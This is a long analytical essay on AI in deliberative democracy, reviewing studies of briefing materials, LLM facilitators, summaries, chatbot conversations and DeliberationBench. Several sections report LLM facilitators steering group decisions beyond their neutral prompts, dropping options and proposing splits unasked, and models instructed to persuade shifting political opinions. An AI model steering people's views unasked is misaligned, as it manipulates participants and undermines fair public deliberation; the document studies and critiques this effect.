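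The third choice was to take the policy options from one state's law. Colorado changed that law within a year. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that companies using these systems no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment. Existing discrimination laws replace the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the revision also moved the starting date to January 2027. An author writing in mid-2026 could have asked people to compare the original Act with the lighter version. In the data-centre polls, whether a ban won depended on which alternative people were offered.

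Smaller wording decisions can matter too. "You can appeal to a human" and "you can appeal to a human if that is technically feasible" describe the same clause, but the second version is more likely to make people ask who decides what is feasible.

### How rarely researchers describe the writing of a briefing

Anna Przybylska and colleagues at the University of Warsaw became interested in briefings after having to write them for projects they ran. For *Procedural aspects of knowledge creating and sharing in mini-publics*, Przybylska, Mazur and Tencer analysed 159 articles on mini-publics published between 1984 and 2021. Only 33 of them, about one in five, identify who helped to prepare the briefing, and eight of those justify the choice of people. Of the 159, 31 describe how the organisers prepared the briefing, and eight of those mention consulting participants about the material before the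 event.

The articles describe the briefing materials more than they explain how the materials were written. "Balance" was the most common description, in 22 articles, followed by accuracy and accessibility with ten each. A reader can't check a claim of balance without knowing who wrote the text, what they left out and who objected.

Researchers may have left these details out of their articles for lack of space, so the counts are better evidence of what researchers report than of what organisers do. These gaps still help to explain why so little evidence exists on the effects of briefings, because nobody can compare methods of preparing them across studies when four in five studies do not describe the method.

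The review also found that only articles about deliberative polls highlighted predefined scenarios that frame the policy options. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations and can in principle propose something that wasn't in the briefing, whereas participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals written by others. The lab can measure change only if the final questionnaire matches the first, so the results cannot include new proposals that come up during the discussions.

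Publishing the material would let outsiders judge it. In July 2023, Connected by Data (2023), a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, complained that the materials from Meta's first forum, on the virtual worlds known as the metaverse, did not appear to have been published. It also found little information about how the organisers had adapted them for different countries. The lab's web page for the October 2025 poll is an improvement, as it links to both the briefing and the final report.

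### The case for vetted briefings

Fishkin responds to such worries by arguing that participants did not depend on the text alone, because they weighed the pros and cons of each proposal and questioned competing experts. Before the event, the advisory committee can correct errors and add missing arguments. During it, an expert who thinks the briefing is misleading can say so in front of everyone.

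In an article for Tech Policy Press, Siu writes that a small group of people behind closed doors often decides how AI systems should behave. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* presents consulting representative samples, with briefing materials, as a way to open up those decisions. This is reasonable, because a company that consults 1,500 people with an imperfect briefing learns more about the public than a company that consults nobody.

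The safeguards overlap, though. In 2023 the committee that approved the briefing also supplied many of the experts, and in the Industry-Wide Forum some people who vetted the briefing then sat on the panels. These people may disagree strongly about policy but still share a view of what the issue is. Participants' own questions are a more independent check, but the groups write them after reading the briefing.

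There is some evidence that discussion brings in other considerations. In the wearables forum, participants talked about strangers' privacy, the loss of critical thinking skills, and glasses that could help disabled people interpret their surroundings. Some of these points may have come from the briefing's pros and cons. Any that did not could still change how participants rated the existing proposals, although participants could not add new ones.

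Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that did not change are also noteworthy, because participants kept them after hearing "all the counter arguments". But the event exposed participants only to the arguments raised in the briefing, on the panels or in their group discussions. If nobody challenged an opinion in any of those places, the fact that participants kept it does not show that it can withstand counterarguments.

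### Polarisation, domination and a shared push

Critics have long suspected that group discussion distorts opinion, whatever the briefing contains. Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested this in *Deliberative Distortions*, using 21 deliberative polls that covered 372 small groups, 5,736 participants and 139 policy issues. Fishkin, one of the researchers, was assessing his own method. The researchers converted every attitude to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how each group changed on each issue, which gave 2,601 cases.

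| Possible distortion | What it means | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Opinions in the group become more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the initial view of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

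All the averages are close to zero. Luskin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical group of 20 people whose average is 0.6. If five members lowered their scores by 0.1 each, the group would moderate by 0.025, slightly more than the typical group did. People did change their minds during these polls, and the average opinion moved by 0.092, ignoring direction, or about a tenth of the scale.

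Several features of the method may explain the result. Participants do not have to reach agreement, moderators discourage shows of hands, and random assignment mixes people with different views. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments rather than following the crowd. Groups in Druckman and Nelson's experiment also did not become more extreme, even when all their members had read the same article.

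A slanted briefing could escape all three measures. The formula for polarisation is

P = (average after − average before) × S

where S is +1 if the group began above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it began below. Suppose a briefing favours AI companies throughout and moves every participant 0.1 in their direction. A group that starts at 0.6 on one proposal ends at 0.7, and P is +0.1. The same group starts at 0.4 on another proposal and ends at 0.5, and P is −0.1. The average is zero. Homogenisation is zero as well, because moving everybody by the same amount leaves the spread of opinion unchanged. Domination also cancels out if the advantaged members start above their group's average as often as below it.

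The study does rule out one kind of slant, since briefings that routinely pushed people further towards the side they already favoured would have produced positive average polarisation. Otherwise it is evidence about the discussions, and it assumes that the briefing was balanced. Luskin and colleagues define the ideal result as the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which they acknowledge nobody can observe.

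### Whether any AI assembly has used a generated briefing

There is no clear record of an assembly on AI in 2025 or 2026 that gave its members a briefing written by an LLM. This is weak evidence that none did, since most published studies of mini-publics do not include who prepared the briefing.

The closest case is the November 2025 wearables forum. Before the event, participants could ask questions of the Stanford Deliberation Chatbot, which the lab had loaded only with the forum's briefing materials. About 180 US participants (56.5%) used it. It did not answer questions that the briefing did not cover.

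Restricting the program to facts from a committee-approved briefing should reduce invented claims, but the program still determines what to emphasize. If someone asks whether AI glasses threaten privacy, it has to select which of the briefing's pros and cons to mention and in what order, and the committee has not reviewed that answer. The program also refuses questions that the briefing doesn't cover, so a participant who suspects an omission and asks about it learns only that the question is off topic.

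People chose whether to use the chatbot, so comparing users with non-users would mix the chatbot's effect with that of prior interest in AI. The lab could offer the chatbot to a random half of the sample. With about 160 people in each half, chance could produce gaps of up to 11 points, so the lab would have to combine several forums to detect a modest effect. It could also publish the questions and answers with names removed, which would show what the chatbot tended to stress.

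Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes joint research on a larger role for AI, which would include collecting themes from the discussions as they happen and supporting the exchange between participants and experts. A model that sorts several hundred questions into a few themes would affect which ones the experts answer. Participants' own questions are one of the method's main protections against a one-sided briefing, so the lab would need to check which kinds of question the model tends to drop.

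## AI facilitators that change what a group decides

Organisers can have a committee check a briefing before participants read it, but an AI facilitator writes its messages during the discussion, so the committee cannot check them in advance. The most direct evidence of how an LLM's messages affect a group's decisions comes from an experiment on charity donations, not AI policy.

### Five minutes to divide a donation

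In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 online participants helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They worked in groups of three for three rounds, with three of the charities in each round. Each person privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed the split with the group in a five-minute text chat, and then divided the budget again. Groups whose members' final splits were closer had more influence on the real donation, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

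The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, ran two studies. In the first, 204 people had a different model as facilitator in each round: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku or OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All three models received the same one-sentence prompt, asking them to help move the group towards an exact split. In the second study, 675 people had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini, each using a different prompt.

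One of those prompts produced a summarising facilitator, which was meant to point out shared themes and disagreements and suggest how to proceed, without proposing a split or adding ideas of its own. The other produced a questioning facilitator, which the researchers call "principles-based". It was instructed to look for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and to send a brief, neutral message whenever one came up.

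The published transcripts show that a model may add a great deal that its prompt did not request. GPT-5 mini opened one round by offering three ways to split the money between a rainforest charity, a charity for children in remote villages and humanitarian aid for Sudan, though no participant had proposed anything yet. One option, labelled "urgent need", gave half the money to Sudan, while another, labelled "prevention & long-term", gave Sudan 20%. The first participant to name a split answered "option b", the "urgent need" split.

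In a round with Gemini, one participant began by giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had given everything to the animal charities, and the first said that would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether the group would accept 50%, 50% and 0%, or whether anyone wanted to argue for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Gemini did not offer the original 20% as an option, and the group gave the orphans nothing.

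### Agreement did not rise, but some shares moved

Parisi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. Agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the questioning one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The facilitators also had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

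The shares that groups agreed on changed for some charities. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than without one, and 5.5 points lower with the questioning facilitator. Each round had three charities, so the average share is 33%, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. In the first study, an animal-welfare charity received a larger share when Gemini facilitated, but that study had no groups without a facilitator, so the comparison depends on groups from the second study.

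The researchers call these results exploratory because they designed the experiment to measure agreement. The second study allows 18 comparisons (nine charities under each of two facilitators), and about one of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The drop for the women's fund was significant at a much stricter level (p < 0.001), but that figure may overstate the certainty because members of a group do not answer independently, and only about 75 groups considered the women's fund under each condition. If group averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points between two sets of 75 groups.

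Parisi and colleagues also compared people's final shares rather than how far each person had moved. So groups that happened to like the women's fund less from the start would look as if a facilitator had steered them. The result is plausible but needs replicating.

The researchers think the facilitators moved shares by repeating participants' proposals. An unusual split then becomes the one everyone discusses, as in the round about orphans. This explanation fits the summarising facilitator, but the questioning one moved the women's fund's share further. Perhaps asking for reasons helps causes that people find easy to justify. In one chat without a facilitator, a participant was reluctant to support the women's fund because it seemed "too vague". The experiment tested neither explanation.

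The closest equivalent in AI policy would be a panel that divides a budget between safety testing, retraining for workers and public access to AI. It is unclear whether a facilitator would move those shares by a similar amount. The panel would probably not notice if it did, because it can't see what it would have decided with a different facilitator.

### Why participants' ratings do not reveal steering

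When Parisi and colleagues asked people in the second study which round they preferred, a clear majority chose one with a facilitator. About 90 people said they preferred the summarising facilitator because it had made the discussion more inclusive, and about 106 gave the same reason for preferring the questioning one.

The transcripts show no such improvement. The researchers measured inequality by how much the number of messages varied within a group, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the questioning one. Participants also sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per round instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per round, more than the three participants combined (128). In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote over 80% of the words in their discussions, and participants preferred both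 to Claude Haiku, which wrote less.

The comments about inclusion came from people who preferred having a facilitator. When all participants rated whether they had felt heard, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more when facilitators steered, but their published questionnaire has no question about trust. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 in all three conditions, so the closest evidence for their claim is the general preference for facilitated rounds.

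Even without the claim about trust, a ministry's satisfaction survey may not show whether a facilitator changed where the money went, because participants can be just as satisfied either way.

### How a summary becomes a frame

A summary shown to a group affects the discussion because the model selects and labels the remarks it includes, and people then respond to the summary instead of the remarks.

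One round with the summarising facilitator shows both steps. A participant had given 40% to a rainforest charity and 30% each to an ocean charity and an orphans' charity, adding that all three seemed important and that they were undecided. The facilitator then listed three proposals, each prioritising a different charity, and attributed the rainforest proposal to this participant. In their next message, the participant explained why the rainforest deserved more. The summary did not determine the outcome, since the last split the group discussed gave the rainforest the smallest share, but it had led an undecided participant to take one side in a three-way disagreement.

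In a consultation, summaries also go to people who did not hear the discussion, such as experts, other tables and the minister. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 LLMs summarise them. To study minority views in more detail, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

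A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower for all the models, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of opinions, the gap was at most 0.002. For scale, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores.

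The researchers also defined minority views by how unusual their content was. By that measure the gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two definitions picked out mostly different people. People who felt alone in needing more information about tariffs often wrote much the same as many others, while someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha did not think of themselves as a minority.

These gaps do not prove that the summaries were unfair, because a summary that covered views in proportion to their support would also cover rare ones less. The scoring model is also imperfect, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. Still, a small loss can grow when organisers summarise summaries. Suppose one participant in ten worries about who will control powerful AI systems. At 15 tables of ten people, about ten tables would include at least one such person (1 − 0.9¹⁰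 is 65%). If half of those tables' summaries mention the concern, it reaches the organisers from five tables. A second summary that lists the three most common themes could then omit it, so the minister would not learn that anyone had raised it.

### Human facilitators steer too

The charity study had no groups with a human facilitator, so it cannot show whether a person would have moved the money less. Other research suggests that human facilitators can have a large influence. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested this with 107 students in a political science class, who discussed their own course requirements in groups of about five and then took a binding vote. The researchers randomly assigned moderators either to stay neutral or to speak in favour of one option.

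With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for a short paper and a final paper instead of three short papers. Support was about 20 points higher in groups whose moderator favoured that option. In a second vote, on exams, support for the more popular option was about 20 points lower when moderators supported the alternative. The more popular option still won both votes. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because there were about 21 groups. Moderators who took a side also gave reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of their position from that of their reasons.

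Those moderators took sides on purpose, whereas Parisi and colleagues' prompts asked for neutrality. A fairer comparison is the national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that Spada and Vreeland describe, where moderators were not told to favour anything. Organisers drew them at random from civil society leaders and public officials. Groups' answers tended to match their moderators' own preferences, and the choice of moderator accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

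When many human facilitators each push their own table toward a view, the pushes partly cancel out. Suppose 15 facilitators each push their table about 10 points in a random direction. The average push across all the tables would typically be 10 ÷ √15, or about 2.6 points. A program that pushes all 15 tables 5 points in the same direction moves the overall result by 5 points, and no single table looks unusual.

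There is less evidence from citizens' assemblies. Zubizarreta and Escobar (2024) remark in *Opening the black box* that research on deliberative democracy has paid surprisingly little attention to facilitation. Observing more assemblies would help only partly, because they differ in their members, topics and experts as well as their facilitators. But observers can describe how facilitators exert pressure. One of the two researchers on the classroom experiment attended weekly meetings of the Participatory Budgeting Council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda strategically and even threaten participants. An LLM could easily arrange an agenda in the same way, though it is unlikely to threaten anyone.

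### More facts and the same decision

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM facilitators. In the study, 281 groups of five each chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each person received only some of the 30 facts about the cities. The full set clearly favoured Eldoron, but the researchers divided the facts so that each person's own list made another city, Myloria, look best.

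The groups chatted for ten minutes. Some had no facilitator, some saw a written reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator from the same pool of online recruits, and some had GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds. The human facilitators and GPT-4o received the same core instructions, to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons, but were given none of the facts.

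| Help for the group | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | Groups in which everyone added a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 1.3 (possibly chance) | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 (possibly chance) | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

GPT-4o brought out more facts, probably because it asked particular people to speak. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. It did better at this than the facilitators in the charity study, which left participation as unequal as before. A quiet person is easier to overlook in a group of five than in a group of three, so a facilitator may have more to correct in the larger group.

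The extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. As in a consultation with a slanted briefing, everything people read was accurate, but the selection favoured one city. Most groups in every condition failed to choose the best city. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups' choices depended more on the facts they mentioned about Myloria than on those about the other cities. A ministry should therefore not expect a skilled facilitator to make up for a one-sided briefing. A facilitator that knew all the facts might do better, but somebody would need to check the content it supplied.

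### Questions before the discussion

An LLM can also help people prepare on their own. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The members of each group read a short, neutral introduction to one of three policies, including police use of live facial recognition in public places, and then discussed it together.

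The participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, which parts they knew and which they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. If they asked it for facts, it suggested looking them up. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Afterwards each person joined a text discussion with two others who had done the same activity.

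Li and colleagues scored the discussions on an index that rewards reasons, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which puts about 62% of the chatbot groups above the median video group. The gains came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection produced no detectable improvement.

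The index is weakened by the researchers' use of the same Google model, Gemma, to run the chatbot and to score the discussions. If Gemma gives higher scores to the kind of argument that its own questions encourage, groups that used the chatbot would get higher marks. Li and colleagues checked Gemma's scores against another Google model's and against people's judgments of 108 messages, and found them consistent.

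The chatbot affected when people revised their opinions more than how much. During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of video viewers. The video group caught up during the discussion, and by the end opinions had moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups and 0.79 in the video groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, and they found no difference between the conditions in which direction opinions changed.

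That conclusion is reasonable for large effects, but only about 130 people did each activity for each policy. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, chance could produce gaps of about 0.24 points between two activities. Participants moved against facial recognition by an average of 0.34 points, so the chatbot could have added or removed a good part of that shift without the researchers detecting it. Unlike the chatbots that researchers build to persuade people one to one, this one did not offer arguments of its own, so the results are little evidence of what a less restrained model would do.

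### Giving a voice to absent groups

People who share a background often miss the same things. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried to correct this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. All the students had chosen to take part, and most already cared about the environment. The assembly included no staff or local residents.

The tool recorded and transcribed a half-hour discussion. GPT-4o then invented three people outside the room whom the university's decisions might affect, each with a name, a biography and a political leaning. The students picked one and read what that person would disagree with and what he or she thought the discussion had left out. Small business owners and campus maintenance workers came up often. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the assembly's expert panel in that person's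 name.

The students rated the tool highly for starting new discussions, and one praised it for finding "blind spots on demand". Some groups adopted its questions about what green policies would cost local businesses, but most of the generated questions did not reach the panel because students found them too general or repetitive. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the trial had no control group, so this could have come from the day's other activities.

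In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, a frame lost most of its effect only in groups where some members had read a different article. A generated character can similarly bring a different view to a group whose members have all read the same briefing, but the designer decides what that view is. Fulay and Roy prompted the model to include at least one person with little interest in sustainability and not to be "overly polite or positive". This was a sensible counterweight in a room of committed environmentalists, but it meant that every set of characters had to include a sceptic, while none had to include, say, someone whose home floods more often as the climate warms.

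A consultation on AI licensing would face the same choice. A start-up founder who cannot afford the paperwork and a patient harmed by an untested diagnostic tool might both be absent, and each would lead the group towards different conclusions. One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy acknowledge the risk, and they did not ask any business owners or maintenance workers whether the characters spoke for them. Organisers could invite members of the absent groups or ask them to review the characters.

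### Moderators that stay out of the argument

Much of the appeal of automated facilitation is its low cost. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so staffing 15 tables would cost $22,500 to $45,000 a day. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could let far more people deliberate by prompting them to reflect, combining thousands of contributions and keeping discussions civil. They insist that AI should not reach conclusions on people's behalf, and concede that preserving minority views in summaries is hard.

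The charity study suggests that this line is difficult to enforce with a prompt alone. Parisi and colleagues also ruled out persuasion and new ideas in their prompts for the second study, yet some shares changed. A safer approach is to limit what the program can do.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes the automated moderator that runs video discussions of about ten people on Stanford University's online platform. It manages a queue in which each speaker gets 45 seconds, encourages people who have not spoken, and intervenes when someone uses uncivil language. It leads the group through a list of proposals with initial arguments for and against each, and helps members choose two questions for the experts. It also asks the group whether they have discussed a proposal enough to move on.

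Nothing on this list involves summarising people's opinions, proposing a compromise or questioning their reasons, all of which the facilitators in the charity study did. Participants rated Stanford's moderator at least as highly as human moderators, but the charity study shows that ratings are a poor guide to whether a facilitator is steering the group. The stronger argument for the platform is that organisers can publish the proposals and arguments in advance.

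This gives the written material most of the influence over how the discussion is framed. Fishkin and colleagues used the platform for a deliberative poll on climate change with nearly 1,000 people in 104 groups, and every group started from the same arguments. The moderator also makes some judgments. If it treats anger as incivility, for example, it will interrupt someone who is angry about losing a job to AI more often than someone who calmly describes the benefits.

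## Chatbot conversations compared with deliberative polls

Unlike an automated moderator that only manages a queue, a chatbot in a private conversation makes many of the arguments itself, and nobody else is there to object. Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx created *DeliberationBench* to test whether such conversations influence people well or badly. The benchmark compares opinion changes after chatbot conversations with those in deliberative polls on the same proposals. The researchers did not want to reward models for leaving opinions unchanged, because someone who learns how a policy works may have good reason to reconsider it.

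### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The 2023 Meta forum supplied 36, all about how chatbots should behave. The other 29 came from three polls on voting rules, climate and energy, and taxes and benefits.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, and each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Three quarters of them discussed the topic for an average of ten minutes with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. In these conversations, the researchers gave the models no position to defend and told them only not to reveal their name or maker. The rest, the control group, talked to a model about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

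About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average change in a person's rating was 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots and 0.94 for the others, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about taxes than about chatbots.

These averages ignore direction. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average change is one point, but average opinion stays the same. People also tend to answer a question slightly differently the second time. If changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 1.6 points would produce an average change of 1.3 points with no net shift. Opinions did change more in the policy conversations than in the travel ones, but the 1.30 average does not measure how far the chatbots moved the group's average opinion.

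To compare the chats with the polls, the researchers calculated the net change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats too (p = 0.01 for the chatbot proposals and p = 0.02 for the others), but the travel group showed no reliable link. Under an ordinary test, those p-values would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, so the shifts in the polls would account for just under a fifth of the variation in the shifts after the chats. The true link could be stronger, because random error in either set of results weakens a correlation.

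The six models had similar effects. They differed reliably on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer reliable after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests. However, each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of two points, chance could produce gaps of about 0.85 points between two models on one proposal. The experiment therefore shows that no model's effect was very different from the others', but it could have missed moderate differences. Participants noticed differences in style and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, yet it changed their opinions about as much.

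### Polls brought the parties closer and chatbots did not

In the original polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points on average, meaning participants' opinions moved closer together. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on the American policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03). The rise in spread was not reliably different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the chatbots failed to bring opinions closer together than that they pushed them apart.

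Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, give reasons not to overstate this contrast. They measured the spread of opinion in all four countries of the 2023 Meta forum by variance, the square of the standard deviation. On the typical question, variance fell by 9.3% among participants and by 5.8% among controls who had only answered the survey twice, so some of the convergence in the polls would probably have happened without deliberation. In Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse, opinions spread further apart on 39% of the questions after deliberation.

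Hewitt and his co-authors suggest that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, meaning that they told users what they wanted to hear. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this idea. The experiment detected no link between sycophancy and opinion change in spoken conversations about feminism, but GPT-4o was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of them, which left few others for comparison. A simpler explanation is that members of a discussion group can move towards one another's views, which a person alone with a chatbot cannot do.

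### The argument that the influence is benign

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, write that an AI system's influence "should resemble the influence that user would have experienced" in a deliberative poll on the same topic. They argue that deliberative polls change minds legitimately because participants hear opposing views, learn facts and change their minds for reasons they accept. People who disagree about tax policy can also agree that this is a fair way to form an opinion on it. The researchers claim, based on the experiment, that chatbots move opinion in the same direction as the polls, and they infer from both claims that the models' effects are broadly desirable.

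The inference also needs an unstated step, that an influence is legitimate if it moves people in the same direction as a legitimate one.

### Whether deliberative polls are a fair standard

Kroner Dale and his co-authors acknowledge assuming that the polls change opinions mainly through information, reflection and discussion. Goyal and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used GPT-4 to score 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberative poll run with 38 American colleges and universities. Groups' opinions moved towards the side that speakers favoured, and moved further when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes. But the briefing could have influenced both what people said and how they later voted, and anecdotes can mislead people as much as slogans can.

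The polls' participants also read framed material. *DeliberationBench* concedes that experts must choose what goes into a briefing, and that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". Another fair briefing might therefore have produced a different standard. The researchers also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its views in much the same way.

The standard is most awkward for the chatbot proposals, which make up more than half of the benchmark. Meta, a partner in the forum that produced them, also makes Llama 4 Scout, one of the models the benchmark evaluates. This makes the forum less independent of the companies whose products it helps assess, though it does not show that anyone biased the results.

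Critics have asked for years whether deliberation itself favours certain values. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined 65 survey statements (a different set from the benchmark's 65) on which participants' views had changed significantly in earlier deliberative polls. The changes tended towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. Gastil and colleagues suggest that discussing the common good may bring such values to mind. The trend was strongest on factual statements, which could reflect learning, a one-sided choice of facts, or both. The study left out statements on which views did not change significantly, so it cannot show how often deliberation moves people this way.

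### Why the two influences might agree

The researchers conclude that talking about the issue, and not merely thinking about it, caused the changes that matched the polls. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the control group talked about travel between the two surveys. That would require a third group whose members thought or wrote about the proposals alone for ten minutes. If that group's opinions moved in the same direction, the chatbot would be responsible for little of the change.

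The proposals themselves may lead people who reflect on them, in a group or with a chatbot, to care more about disclosure. About a third of the 36 chatbot proposals depend on whether users, or the people they write to, know what the chatbot is doing. One would make chatbots as humanlike as possible "even if the user is not informed", and another would do so if the user is informed. The travel group read the same proposals, so reading alone was probably not enough to have this effect, but reading and reflecting might be.

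Models and briefing writers also draw on much of the same published material. If experts mostly discuss chatbots in terms of transparency, a model and a briefing will both stress transparency. The models' training data may even have included reports on the polls. Agreement between a model and a briefing may therefore add little evidence that either is right, just as agreement between two newspapers adds little if both rely on the same press release.

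Shared values could have the same effect. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved British participants towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when it was not told to take a side. If chatbots and deliberative polls both lean towards egalitarian positions, their results will match, but this would not reassure someone who thinks deliberation is biased in that direction.

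The benchmark compares average shifts, which can hide differences in how people changed their minds. Goyal and colleagues measured whether participants kept the same order from least to most supportive. On 93% of the questions in the 2023 forum, deliberation changed that order more than answering the survey twice did. A chatbot could match a poll's average shift by moving everyone up one point, which would leave the order unchanged.

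### From the same direction to a good influence

Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that models could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They therefore want other tests of accuracy and fairness alongside their own. The experiment asked participants how accurate the chatbots seemed, which is a weak check because most participants did not know the facts beforehand.

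The benchmark would also fail to detect an omission shared by the briefing and the chatbot. If neither a briefing on AI glasses nor a chatbot mentions the people whom the wearer might record, support for letting the wearer control recording could rise in both settings, and the similarity would count in the chatbot's favour. The benchmark could also penalise a chatbot for giving people an important fact missing from the briefing, if that fact moved them away from the poll's result. The researchers concede this and propose investigating each large divergence individually.

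They also concede that their results apply only to Americans, and that other traditions may not share the standard, which comes from Western liberal democracy. Opinions and facts change, so poll results go out of date. They left out immigration for this reason, and expect that many of the proposals they used will need new polls soon. They plan to use simulated users for routine checks and run human experiments when a simulation gives an unusual result, but they have not yet validated this approach.

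The benchmark is more useful as a warning sign. If chatbots moved people in the opposite direction from most deliberative polls, somebody should find out why. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a zero or negative correlation would be cause for concern, but they do not want developers to train models to match the polls. The evidence supports this use of the benchmark better than it supports the abstract's stronger suggestion that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects".

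### What a change of instructions does

Hewitt also worked on the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which researchers told 19 models to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They measured the net shift in opinion in the intended direction, compared with a control group. The table shows three of their results alongside Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, in which 616 people either talked to GPT-4o about feminism or recorded their own views.

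| Experiment | Instruction to the model | Net shift |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism, 0 to 10 scale | No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| | Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| | Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| Political issues, 100-point scale | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 8.34 in the intended direction |
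| | Persuade with facts and evidence | 10.60 in the intended direction |
| | The most persuasive mix of model, training and instructions | 15.9 in the intended direction (estimate) |

The 8.34 is a net shift, equivalent to 0.83 on a ten-point scale. The *DeliberationBench* figures of 0.94 to 1.30 are higher, but they count changes in both directions and random variation, so they don't show that its chatbots, which were not told to persuade, had more influence. *DeliberationBench* describes its chatbots' effect as modest next to that of models told to persuade.

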